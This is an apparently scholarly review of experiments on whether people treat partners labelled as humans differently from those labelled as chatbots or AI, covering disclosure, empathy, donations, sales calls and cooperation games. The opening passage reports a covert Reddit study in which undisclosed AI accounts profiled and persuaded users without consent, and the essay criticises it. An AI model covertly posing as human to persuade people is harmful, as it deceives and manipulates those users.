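The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people who had not consented, profiled them from their posting histories, and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They also said the team's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", but the team switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are not debating bots.

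The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. According to a university statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers had not followed it. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised and decided not to publish after the public reaction. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

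The researchers could not have measured covert persuasion if they had announced it to the people they wanted to persuade, but that does not explain why they did not ask the moderators, who said they would have refused. Foote and colleagues did ask the moderators of 58 subreddits, and ended up with seven communities. Asking permission may make the sample less representative, since communities that welcome an experiment with bots may differ from those that do not. But covert accounts alone could not have shown whether identity matters, even if everyone had agreed to them, because testing that requires some people to know they are talking to an AI.

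Commenters on the Retraction Watch article disagreed about the answer. One argued that the words had the effect, no matter who wrote them. Another said they changed their mind online only when they felt they were talking to a person, and would become "unpersuadable" if bots became common.

### Guessing which political accounts are bots

Political bots on social media rarely carry a label, so users have to guess which accounts are bots, and their guesses depend partly on their politics. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, asked 656 people to tell bots from humans by looking at Twitter profiles. Participants found conservative profiles harder to classify, and Republicans did worse on the task than Democrats. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans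 for bots.

Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, found a similar bias when 151 people judged 24 Twitter accounts. Participants who knew Twitter well judged accounts they disagreed with to be more bot-like than accounts they agreed with. These participants also considered the accounts they agreed with more credible, which seems to explain part of the difference.

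This bias would distort any study that compares how people treat accounts they think are human with how they treat accounts they think are bots. The quality of the conversation probably distorted the donation experiment in a similar way. If people shared fewer posts from accounts they suspected were bots, suspicion might seem to have reduced sharing, even if people had only been more suspicious of posts they already disliked.

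## Conversation, self-disclosure and closeness with a supposed human or chatbot

People can judge a Twitter account just by looking at its page. In a private conversation they also have to reply, so researchers can study what people write to a supposed human or chatbot as well as what they think of it.

### What people write

Shechtman and Horowitz adapted the desert survival task from the teamwork experiment. Participants discussed it by text with the same scripted program, which was presented as either a computer or a person next door.

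Shechtman and Horowitz analysed the messages using interpersonal theory, a psychological approach to how people deal with one another. They separated messages about the relationship from those about the task or the conversation itself. A relationship message may express warmth or hostility, and may try to influence the partner or give way to them. For example, one participant wrote "I definitely would be thankful to have you by my side".

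People who thought their partner was human wrote more words, spent longer on the conversation and made more than four times as many relationship statements. Outside judges who read the conversations could tell with high accuracy which kind of partner the participant believed they had.

The researchers also measured how assertive each participant was and varied how assertively the program wrote. When the program was assertive, people tried to influence it in return, and assertive people got into hostile power struggles with it, but both happened only if they thought it was human.

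Because the program drew on the same prepared comments under both labels, these differences are strong evidence against the belief-independence claim, at least for talk about the relationship. The result for hostility is less certain. Only 130 participants remained after exclusions, or about 16 for each of the eight combinations of label, participant and program if split evenly. With groups that small, hostility towards the supposed computer may have been rare rather than absent.

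Gambino and Liu expected people to be ruder to machines, but in this experiment people were more hostile to the supposed human. They may have felt that winning an argument would gain them some status only if their opponent was a person.

Mou and Xu (2017), in *The media inequality*, studied conversations that people had started for their own reasons. Six users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat each supplied transcripts of their first chat with a new human acquaintance and their first chat with Little Ice, a Microsoft chatbot with the personality of a lively, sometimes naughty 17-year-old girl. Then 245 people each read both transcripts from one user, without knowing that the same user was in both or that one partner was a chatbot.

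On a seven-point scale, readers rated the users' self-disclosure at an average of 4.03 with the human and 3.30 with Little Ice, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The users also seemed more agreeable with the human (4.37 against 3.84), more extroverted (4.21 against 3.79) and less neurotic (3.69 against 3.98). Readers saw no significant difference in how much the users tried to control the conversation.

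Mou and Xu varied both who wrote the messages and who users believed wrote them. Little Ice's messages differed from those of the human acquaintances, and so did the topics. One user was introducing his company to a professional contact, and another was planning a project with a fellow student. People may have seemed more reserved with Little Ice because it replied oddly or because they had nothing to arrange with it. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the belief-independence claim.

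Mou and Xu also studied only six users. Their 245 readers were enough to measure precisely how those six came across, but six users are too few to show how chatbot users in general behave. One of the six seemed about as open and as neurotic with Little Ice as with the human.

The measure of self-disclosure has a further problem. The example item that Mou and Xu give is about whether people often tell the user about themselves, so it measures how much others confide in the user rather than how much the user confides in them. If the other items are similar, users may have scored lower with Little Ice because the chatbot revealed little about itself.

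### Confiding in a partner labelled as a chatbot

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found no sign that people responded differently to a supposed chatbot than to a supposed human. They asked some participants to talk about their feelings about something that concerned them, and others to describe their schedule for the day. Everyone talked to a real person, but the researchers told half of them it was a chatbot. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho explains that the team used this Wizard-of-Oz design because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to people's feelings.

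People who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner than those who had described their schedule. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot disclosed as much, and benefited about as much, as those who thought they were talking to a human.

Ho concluded that confiding in a chatbot could have the same immediate benefits as confiding in a person, provided the chatbot replied as well as a person would. Ho explained this by arguing that people instinctively react to a computer partner as they would to a human one. But the experiment was supposed to test that claim, so the claim cannot justify reading a non-significant difference as equality.

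A better argument for Ho's conclusion is that the measures were sensitive enough to detect the effect of the topic. However, the label could have had a smaller effect than the topic did, and with only 98 people the study could not rule out one large enough to matter.

Ho soon found evidence that identity does matter for some outcomes. *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (Ho, 2018), a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment that varied both whether the partner validated or invalidated people's troubles and whether people thought the partner was a chatbot. People's immediate reactions depended only on how the partner responded, but their disclosure and later well-being also depended on who they thought the partner was. An experiment that measures mood only at the end of a conversation would miss any effect that appears later.

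*Digital Confessions* (Croes et al., 2024) compared a human partner with a chatbot in a study of 286 people, and also varied how much empathy the partner showed. People reported disclosing equally intimate information to both. They were less afraid that the chatbot would judge them, but trusted the human more.

Croes and colleagues interpreted the equal intimacy as consistent with CASA. Their sample was almost three times as large as Ho's, but it was still too small to show equivalence by strict standards. Even if the two groups had the same average, a 90% confidence interval would extend about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which is wider than the limits that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used.

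Only people's sense of anonymity was directly related to how intimately they disclosed, so the data give little support to the idea that less fear of judgement and less trust with the chatbot cancelled each other out. If they had, the equal intimacy would not mean that people responded to the two partners in the same way. The study does show that one outcome can be similar while others differ. An experiment that measured only trust would have favoured the human, while measuring only fear of judgement would have favoured the chatbot.

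In other research, people have confided more in machines than in humans. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent operated by a machine than with one operated by a human. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes similar findings, in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer worried less about the impression they made and showed their emotions more intensely. But it also cites research suggesting that distrust of algorithms may outweigh this advantage in health care, where more is at stake.

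### When people doubt the human label

A small experiment suggests that labelling a chatbot as human can change people's behaviour even when they doubt the label. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to the same chatbot twice, introduced once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant named "Sam". The chatbot asked about topics such as health, work and social life.

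Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and their answers to it expressed stronger emotions. They did not trust either one significantly more than the other.

Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concluded that the introduction itself had caused the difference, even without participants believing that Sam was human. If he is right, studies that use labels to test the effects of belief have a problem, because the label has an effect of its own.

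There are other explanations. Someone who suspects a chatbot but sees a 30% chance of a human reader may take more care over an answer than someone who is certain it is a chatbot. Each participant also saw both labels, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing and respond accordingly. With only 22 participants, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Becoming friends with real and invented students

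*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, by Tobias Kleinert and colleagues, separately tested the effects of whether a human or an AI wrote the partner's answers and whether the partner was labelled as human or AI. The 492 participants, students recruited in Germany in 2024, took part in a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers get to know each other by answering the same series of questions.

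Students answered eight small-talk questions or eight more personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued most in a friendship. After each answer, they read their partner's answer to the same question, which had been written beforehand. The human answers came from six students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The AI answers came from Google's PaLM 2 model, which the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer for each.

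Because the partner's answers were written in advance, the label could not affect them, but the partner also never reacted to anything the participant revealed. These students only exchanged answers with a stranger, whereas Ho's participants had someone who listened to them.

To measure closeness, Kleinert and colleagues showed students nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees, and asked which best represented them and their partner. One analysis covered 322 students, all of whom believed their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations (p = .028). After small talk, the average was higher for the real students, at 4.33 compared with 3.82, but not significantly.

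The students had also rated closeness before the eight questions. By then they had read only the partner's name, age, home and subject of study, which the AI had written for everyone, so any difference between the groups must have been due to chance. Subtracting the published increases from the final averages gives each group's average rating at the start.

| Type of talk and writer (all labelled human) | Before | After | Increase |
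|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk, people's answers | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
| Small talk, AI's answers | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Deep talk, people's answers | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Deep talk, AI's answers | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |

More than half of the AI's advantage in deep talk existed before students read any of the answers that differed. If we compare the increases instead, the advantage falls from 0.63 points to 0.26. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.63, so the AI may have been no better than the real students.

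Kleinert and colleagues had registered in advance that they would analyse only the final ratings. They argued that subtracting the earlier ratings could remove part of the effect they wanted to study, because students who knew they would talk to an AI might already feel less close to it. This is a good reason when comparing labels, but it does not apply when comparing writers whom everyone believed to be human.

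An equivalence test that combined small talk and deep talk compared the increases in closeness after the AI's answers and after people's answers. The average increases differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, well within the limits of plus and minus 0.35. This is good evidence that the AI's answers created about as much closeness as people's answers overall. But it is not evidence for the belief-independence claim, because the test did not include anyone who thought their partner was an AI.

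Kleinert and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage in deep talk to self-disclosure. The AI's answers used more words about the self, emotions and social life than people's answers did, scoring 38.0 compared with 32.3 in word-counting software. Students also felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher. But this comparison involves only six invented students and six real ones, who may have differed in many other ways.

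Self-disclosure by a chatbot does not always help. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021) found that a chatbot that talked about itself without offering emotional support relieved people's stress less than one that did not respond to their stress. People may welcome a story about the chatbot's own troubles in a getting-acquainted exercise but find it irritating when they need help.

### How the AI label changed closeness

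The other analysis by Kleinert and colleagues compared partners labelled as human with partners labelled as AI. It covered 334 students who had deep talk, including 164 from the earlier analysis. Closeness ratings averaged 4.17 among those who thought their partner was human and 3.72 among those who thought it was an AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = .028).

Students also wrote about 8% less to a supposed AI than to a supposed human (about 182 words in total compared with 198, p = .022). This difference was also about a quarter of a standard deviation. The share of words that counted as self-disclosure was almost the same, so a researcher could report either equal disclosure or less disclosure, depending on whether the measure adjusts for length.

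Kleinert and colleagues suggest that students felt less close to the supposed AI because they were less motivated to engage with it. Students who wrote more did feel closer to their partner, but feeling close may also have made them write more.

Closeness increased during the conversation under both labels, by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 points with the human label. It ended 0.45 points lower with the AI label, but most of that difference, 0.27 points, was there before the eight questions. Some of the initial difference may have been chance, but it is what we would expect if people start with a lower opinion of a machine and then respond to its answers much as they would to a person's.

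The paper's title says that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that when partners were labelled as AI, students felt equally close to the AI's characters and the real students, at about 3.7 each. But the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = .155). The title's claim repeats the mistake of treating a significant result and a non-significant one as different. The data are compatible with a similar AI advantage under both labels.

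Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game in which students could send real money to their partner. They dropped the measure because nearly half of the students sent the maximum, which left little room to detect differences. So we do not know whether feeling less close to their partner made students less trusting.

### Empathy from a supposed human or AI

People often confide to get sympathy, as well as to get to know someone, and the human or AI label has a more consistent effect when they want sympathy. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI.

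Rubin and colleagues gave people replies written by a language model. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The human label also made them feel more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. These differences persisted when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them.

The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings or care. This makes sense because such replies describe the writer's state of mind. "I feel sad for you" is comforting partly because somebody feels sad, and people have reason to doubt that an AI does. But they can judge whether a reply shows an understanding of their problem by reading it, no matter who wrote it. The uncanny valley of mind hypothesis also predicts this pattern for tender replies.

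Rubin and colleagues also asked people who saw the human label whether they thought an AI had helped with the reply. Those who suspected this found the reply less empathic, but they may have become suspicious because the reply seemed cold.

In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) asked participants to describe a recent emotional experience, wait a minute and then read a reply that they thought came from an AI or another participant. Zhao used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 to write the replies, and analysed data from 272 people.

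On average, people rated the empathy of replies labeled as human at 9.15 out of 10 and those labeled as AI at 8.46. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study. People also reported more mutual warmth, energy and trust with a supposed human. That difference was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 in the original.

Zhao found that the label made the most difference to the parts of empathy concerned with sharing feelings and caring. The gap for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. This fits the pattern across the original studies, but it does not show that people felt equally understood under both labels. Zhao did not replicate the finding about suspected AI help, although the sample may have been too small to detect it.

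People rated replies highly even when they thought an AI had written them, so they did not reject its sympathy. This is consistent with the social-rules claim. However, they rated replies from the same model differently depending on who they thought had written them, which contradicts the belief-independence claim.

PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people first rated an AI's therapy transcripts higher for empathy than a human's. After the researchers revealed who had written each transcript, people gave the human text higher scores for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness, although the facts in the transcripts had not changed. The result for correctness also goes against the favourable half of the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate.

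Rubin and colleagues found that people consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. An experiment that assigns everyone a partner cannot detect this preference. People might benefit as much from talking to a chatbot as to a human, but still avoid starting the conversation.

### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If an AI label lowers people's responses by a quarter of a standard deviation, as it seems to have done in the study by Kleinert and colleagues, an experiment with 98 people would find a significant difference only about one time in four, and one with 286 people slightly more than half the time. The non-significant differences Ho and Croes reported are therefore compatible with a real effect of this size.

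But sample size cannot explain all the differences between these results. Shechtman and Horowitz analyzed only 130 participants and found more than four times as many relationship statements with a supposed human. Lucas and colleagues found that people were more willing to confide in machines, and larger samples would not reverse that result. These findings suggest that the size and direction of the label's effect depend on the outcome measured or the conversation.

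The year of the study may matter too, though there is no simple trend. The label made a large difference in 2003, no detectable difference in Ho's experiment in 2018, and a modest one in 2024. The effect should not have returned if people had gradually become used to treating chatbots like humans, and it might have been larger in 2024 than in 2003 if they had gradually learned scripts for machines. But the three studies measured different things, so they cannot show how the same response changed over time.

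Low expectations of chatbots at the time could still explain Ho's result. In 2018, participants who thought a chatbot was responding sensitively to their worries were seeing far better replies than real chatbots could give. According to expectancy violation theory, this pleasant surprise should have made them respond better to the chatbot, which could have offset a general preference for humans. Fluent, sympathetic replies from an AI are less surprising today, so that preference may be easier to detect. This explanation is only a possibility, because Ho did not measure participants' expectations.

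Which outcome a study measures explains more of the variation in results. People often rate a supposed human as closer or more empathic, and they put more effort into the relationship. But they may reveal just as much about themselves to a supposed chatbot, and they may fear its judgement less. Someone can tell a chatbot a secret because it won't judge them and still doubt that it cares. Lew and Walther found a similar difference between how people judged a chatbot's service and whether they saw it as a potential friend.

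However, some results still conflict when sorted by outcome. Ho's participants felt as warmly towards a supposed chatbot as towards a supposed human, whereas the students in Kleinert and colleagues' study felt less close to a supposed AI. Ho's participants also felt equally good after the conversation whichever partner they thought they had, but the replies that Rubin and colleagues studied made people feel better when they thought a human had written them.

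The type of conversation may explain the remaining differences. Ho's participants spent much of the conversation putting their own feelings into words, which may help no matter who is listening. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people judged the partner's responses, and the label mattered most when those responses expressed shared feeling or care. The students in the Fast Friends Procedure were trying to form an impression of a stranger, so it is not surprising that they cared whether the stranger was a real person.

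If this explanation is right, a chatbot could replace a human listener more easily than a human friend. An experimenter could test this by asking people to describe a problem to a partner labelled as a human or an AI. The partner could merely acknowledge what they said, show that it understood, or say that it shared their feelings. If the explanation holds, the label should matter least for the acknowledgement and most for the shared feelings. The experimenter should also follow up some weeks later, because Ho's dissertation suggests that the partner's identity can affect well-being after the conversation even when immediate reactions are similar.

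## Requests for donations, purchases and cooperation

A request for money is a harder test of a social response than a rating, which is free to give, because someone who feels obliged to a partner has to pay to act on that feeling. The experiment with the chatbot Jessie measured donations. Other researchers have counted purchases made over the phone, or had people play games for cash with partners labelled as humans or machines.

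### How Jessie asked for a donation

Shi and colleagues recruited their 790 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person received $2 for about 15 minutes of surveys and conversation, and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The name "Jessie" or "Jessie [bot]" appeared before every message, so participants saw it at least ten times.

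The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four openings:

- No questions: Jessie asked for a donation straight after the greeting.
- Non-personal questions: Jessie asked whether people had heard of Save the Children and whether they had given to a charity before.
- Personal questions: Jessie asked whether people were aware of the dangers children face in conflict areas, and whether they had children themselves.
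- Both: Jessie asked all four questions.

Jessie then asked for a donation. If people hesitated, it made six kinds of appeal in a fixed order. It first cited the charity's good reputation, the suffering of children and what a donation could achieve. Then it said it would donate too, suggested that even a small sum would help, and told a personal story. Once someone agreed, Jessie asked how much they would give and whether they would consider giving more, then confirmed the amount.

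Shi and colleagues print a conversation between Jessie and a parent of two who hates "to think of any child suffering". The participant offered $1, raised it to $2 when Jessie asked for more, and ended by telling Jessie how great it had been to chat.

Afterwards, participants completed a survey that asked whether they thought their partner was a human or a chatbot. They then entered their actual donation in private, so they could go back on what they had promised. Shi and colleagues mainly analysed whether people gave anything, because the $2 limit left little room for the amounts to vary.

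Shi and colleagues inferred from CASA that the results would be equivalent, and they also expected personal questions to raise donations. Based on the uncanny valley of mind, they hypothesized that the effect of personal questions would depend on the partner's identity, because such questions might make people uncomfortable.

### Results by label and by belief

Overall, 45% of participants gave something. The answer to whether identity mattered depends on which people are compared.

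| Comparison | Donations | Ratings of Jessie and the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by label | No clear difference | Slightly more natural with "[bot]"; no other significant difference |
| Everyone, by belief | More likely from people who thought Jessie was human (coefficient 0.44) | Higher on all seven measures from people who thought Jessie was human |
| Only people who believed their label, by label | Less likely with "[bot]" (coefficient −0.52) | Lower on all seven measures with "[bot]" |

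The coefficients come from logistic regression, which models the odds of giving, or the number of people who give divided by the number who do not. A coefficient of 0.44 multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.44</sup>, or about 1.55. If 41% of the people who thought Jessie was a bot gave something, their odds were 41 ÷ 59, or 0.69. Multiplying by 1.55 gives 1.08, which corresponds to 52%. Because about 35% of all participants thought Jessie was human, together these rates give the overall rate of 45%. So, ignoring the other variables in the model, about 11 more people in every hundred gave when they thought their partner was human.

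The coefficient of −0.52 multiplies the odds by 0.59, a gap of similar size. This result adds little to the first because it comes from some of the same people. If the two labels were equally common, about 390 of the 790 participants believed the label they saw, and all of them are also in the comparison by belief.

Personal questions did not raise donations overall. The groups that heard no questions gave slightly more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Personal questions did seem to work better on people who thought Jessie was human. Compared with asking nothing, their effect on the odds of giving was about 2.8 times as large in this group as among people who thought Jessie was a bot. Shi and colleagues concluded that people dislike personal questions from a bot.

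A participant's comment suggests another explanation. This person said they thought Jessie was human because Jessie had asked whether they were a parent and had seemed "very warm and interested in my life". So the question itself influenced what people believed. People who found it touching may have been more likely than those who found it mechanical to decide that Jessie was human and to donate. Personal questions would then seem to work only when they come from a human, even if believing Jessie was human had no effect on donations.

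Shi and colleagues counted participants as suspicious if those participants disagreed with the label they were shown. The effect of suspicion depended on the label. Participants who saw only the name "Jessie" and thought it was a bot were the least likely to donate. Shi and colleagues saw this as further support for the uncanny valley of mind, and suggested that a bot with a seemingly human identity makes people uncomfortable.

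But this finding largely repeats the comparison by belief. Suspicious people who saw "Jessie" thought it was a bot, whereas suspicious people who saw "Jessie [bot]" thought it was human. If people give more when they think their partner is human, suspicion will go with smaller donations under the first label and larger ones under the second. To test for discomfort, Shi and colleagues would have to compare people who thought Jessie was a bot without seeing the tag with people who thought so after seeing it. Even a clear difference between those groups could have another cause, because people who saw the tag could learn from it that Jessie was a bot, while the others probably concluded this from a clumsy conversation.

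People also broke promises to Jessie, sometimes agreeing to give $2 and then giving nothing. Among participants who believed their label, the odds of giving a different amount from the one they had named were about twice as high if they thought Jessie was human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people promise generously to save face in front of a human and feel less pressure in front of a bot. If they are right, counting promises would exaggerate the advantage of a human partner. However, people who thought Jessie was human gave more often, so they probably also made more promises that could be broken.

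### Whether the donations count against CASA

Shi and colleagues concluded that their results contradicted CASA. They based this on two comparisons, one that grouped participants by what they believed their partner was and one that included only participants who believed the label they were given. Neither comparison preserves random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The randomised comparison suggests that adding "[bot]" to a charity chatbot's name has little effect on donations, though the paper gives no estimate of the effect. With about 395 people per group, the 95% margin of error on a difference in donation rates is about seven percentage points either way, so a charity could still lose several donors per hundred people asked. The comparison cannot test the belief-independence claim, because the tag barely changed people's beliefs.

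The comparison by belief cannot settle that claim either, because the quality of the conversation may have biased it. The decision to donate may have biased it too, because people reported what they thought Jessie was after they had agreed or refused. Someone who has just promised $2 may prefer to think that a person asked for it.

The donations are therefore weak evidence against the belief-independence claim, and they do not conflict with the social-rules claim. Shi and colleagues also mention an earlier study that bears on the equal-strength claim. It used the same task with human persuaders, and 54% of people gave, nine percentage points more than with Jessie. But the researchers ran the two studies separately. Jessie also sometimes misunderstood what people wrote, so better messages could explain the human persuaders' advantage.

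*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) wrongly cites Shi and colleagues as showing that people are more willing to donate to a chatbot with a human name. Both versions of the chatbot in Shi and colleagues' study were called Jessie, and people who believed it was human were more likely to donate.

Novozhilova and colleagues had 76 students chat with an animal charity's supposed chatbot. A hidden researcher typed its replies from a script. For half of the students, the chatbot introduced itself as Benji and claimed to have worked at the charity for two years. This did not make them more willing to give. But when the students were asked how much of a $10 raffle prize they would donate, 82% offered all of it, which left little room for a more appealing chatbot to raise the total.

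### Telling customers that the caller is a bot

A spoken announcement at the start of a phone call is harder to overlook than a tag after a name, and it had a much larger effect in *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019). A financial services company called more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a human worker or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when customers were told the chatbot was a machine. All callers followed a highly structured script.

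When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation reduced purchases by 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers. If ten customers in a hundred had bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about two would have bought from the disclosed one.

The calls are much better evidence against the belief-independence claim than the donations to Jessie, because the same program made them with and without disclosure and customers were spending their own money. *Machines vs. Humans* reports that customers who knew about the chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their curtness fits Gambino and Liu's argument that people worry less about embarrassing a machine.

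The setting may partly explain the size of the drop. People who receive an unexpected sales call are often looking for a reason to end it, and learning that the caller is a bot gives them one. They can also infer that the company is probably making thousands of identical calls. They might be equally unimpressed by a human who admitted to reading the same script to everyone. Luo and colleagues found that the drop remained when they accounted for people who hung up, but such checks cannot separate a dislike of machines from a dislike of mass marketing.

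The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, as one would expect if people learn scripts for machines from experience. It was also smaller when the disclosure came late. This may be because customers had grown to like the chatbot, but a late disclosure also has less of the conversation left to affect.

In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo offered a more speculative explanation, citing the *Terminator* films as a sign that people have always been wary of robots. If people were generally wary in this way, similar losses should appear wherever a company identifies its chatbot, but a larger field experiment found a much smaller loss.

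*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025) reports on a voice chatbot that called 11,000 truck drivers for a platform that matches drivers with loads. Telling drivers at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot made them about 11% less likely to respond. The drivers were hearing about paid work from a platform they already used, which may be why fewer were put off. The outcomes also differ, since answering a dispatcher is easier than buying a financial product.

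Xu and colleagues also made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. This raised the chance of a response by 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1%. The humanlike speech still helped when the chatbot was identified as a machine. This partly supports the threshold model, in which realistic behaviour can make up for knowing that no person is in control. The drivers gave no sign of being put off by a known machine that hesitated like a person, contrary to what the uncanny valley of mind would suggest.

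### Cooperation with true and false labels

Economists study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players can gain. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, each player earns three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns five and the other earns nothing. A player always earns more by defecting in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

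In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half played with another person, and the rest with a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent defection. The researchers told some people the truth about whether their partner was human and told others the opposite, which produced all four combinations of actual and stated partner.

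People cooperated in 46% of rounds when their partner was actually the algorithm and 41% when it was another human, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when their partner was labelled a bot. Cooperation was therefore highest when the algorithm was labelled human. When honestly labelled, the algorithm got less cooperation than an honestly labelled human for much of the game, and matched one by the end only because cooperation between humans had fallen so much.

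Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the label's effect as a prejudice that people bring to the game. But the label made no significant difference in the first round, before anyone had seen how their partner played. It did in the second and third rounds, whether or not the partner had cooperated. The first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule out a prejudice from the start, but people may instead have interpreted the same moves differently depending on the label, for example by seeing a cooperative move as an offer of friendship when it came from a human and as an opportunity when it came from a machine.

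The label also changed how the algorithm played. Because people defected more against a labelled bot, the algorithm predicted less cooperation and made fewer attempts to restore it. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore have come from feedback between people's defections and the algorithm's play, although the label started it.

An additional group of 190 people learned that their partner was a bot and read that players tend to be "better off if they treat the bot as if it were a human". They cooperated no more than people who had not read this. Reeves and Nass had thought it took effort not to treat a machine socially, but these people did not treat the bot like a human even after reading that players usually benefit from doing so.

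The experiment is strong evidence against the belief-independence claim for cooperation, but it was little like a chat. The players exchanged no messages, so the game lacked natural language and a familiar human role, two of Nass and Moon's three cues. A defender of the human-script account could reasonably say that nothing in the game would have activated a script for conversation.

### Lower expectations or less concern

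People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to cooperate less, or because they do not mind if it loses, since a program has no use for money. To separate these reasons, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions for real people, who kept the winnings.

The main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games. In the trust game, one player decides whether to rely on the other to share a gain. The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that nobody can profit by exploiting a partner who cooperates. In the coordination game, both players win if they pick the same option. The table shows how often people made the choice that tends to benefit both players.

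| Choice | When a human decided for the other side | When ChatGPT decided for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picking the most common option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

All these differences were statistically significant. When people divided a sum of money with someone, they also offered about 6% less if ChatGPT would decide that person's reply.

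Lower expectations must be part of the explanation. In the coordination game, selfish and generous players want the same thing, so the nine-point gap cannot be due to a lack of concern for the partner. Participants found ChatGPT less cooperative and less trustworthy than humans, and those who found it harder to predict lost more by playing with it. Their doubts may have had some basis, since Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination.

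Reduced concern for equality also seems to matter. Participants reported caring less about an equal outcome when ChatGPT decided for the other person, even though that person still received the money. This is harder to justify than low expectations, because the person loses just as much from an unequal outcome whoever makes the decision.

In some groups, participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the other side's decision. They cooperated as much as people who knew they were facing a human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT and about 41% of decisions were delegated to it. If people reduced their cooperation in proportion to the chance of facing a machine, these groups should have cooperated somewhat less. They may have treated the other side as human when they were unsure.

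The format of the experiment may also have made the gaps in the table larger than they would be if each participant had faced only one kind of partner. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, each participant made two decisions in every game, one for a human and one for ChatGPT. Being asked for both encourages people to make them different. Participants who did not know who would decide made only one choice, so they had no such contrast.

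*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a more lifelike procedure with far fewer people. Thirty participants each played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against three opponents, described as a human, a program with fixed rules and a language model. All three were actually GPT-4 Turbo. People cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the opponent described as human, 47.5% with the one described as a rule-based program and 47.7% with the one described as a language model. They also took longer to decide when they thought they were playing a human.

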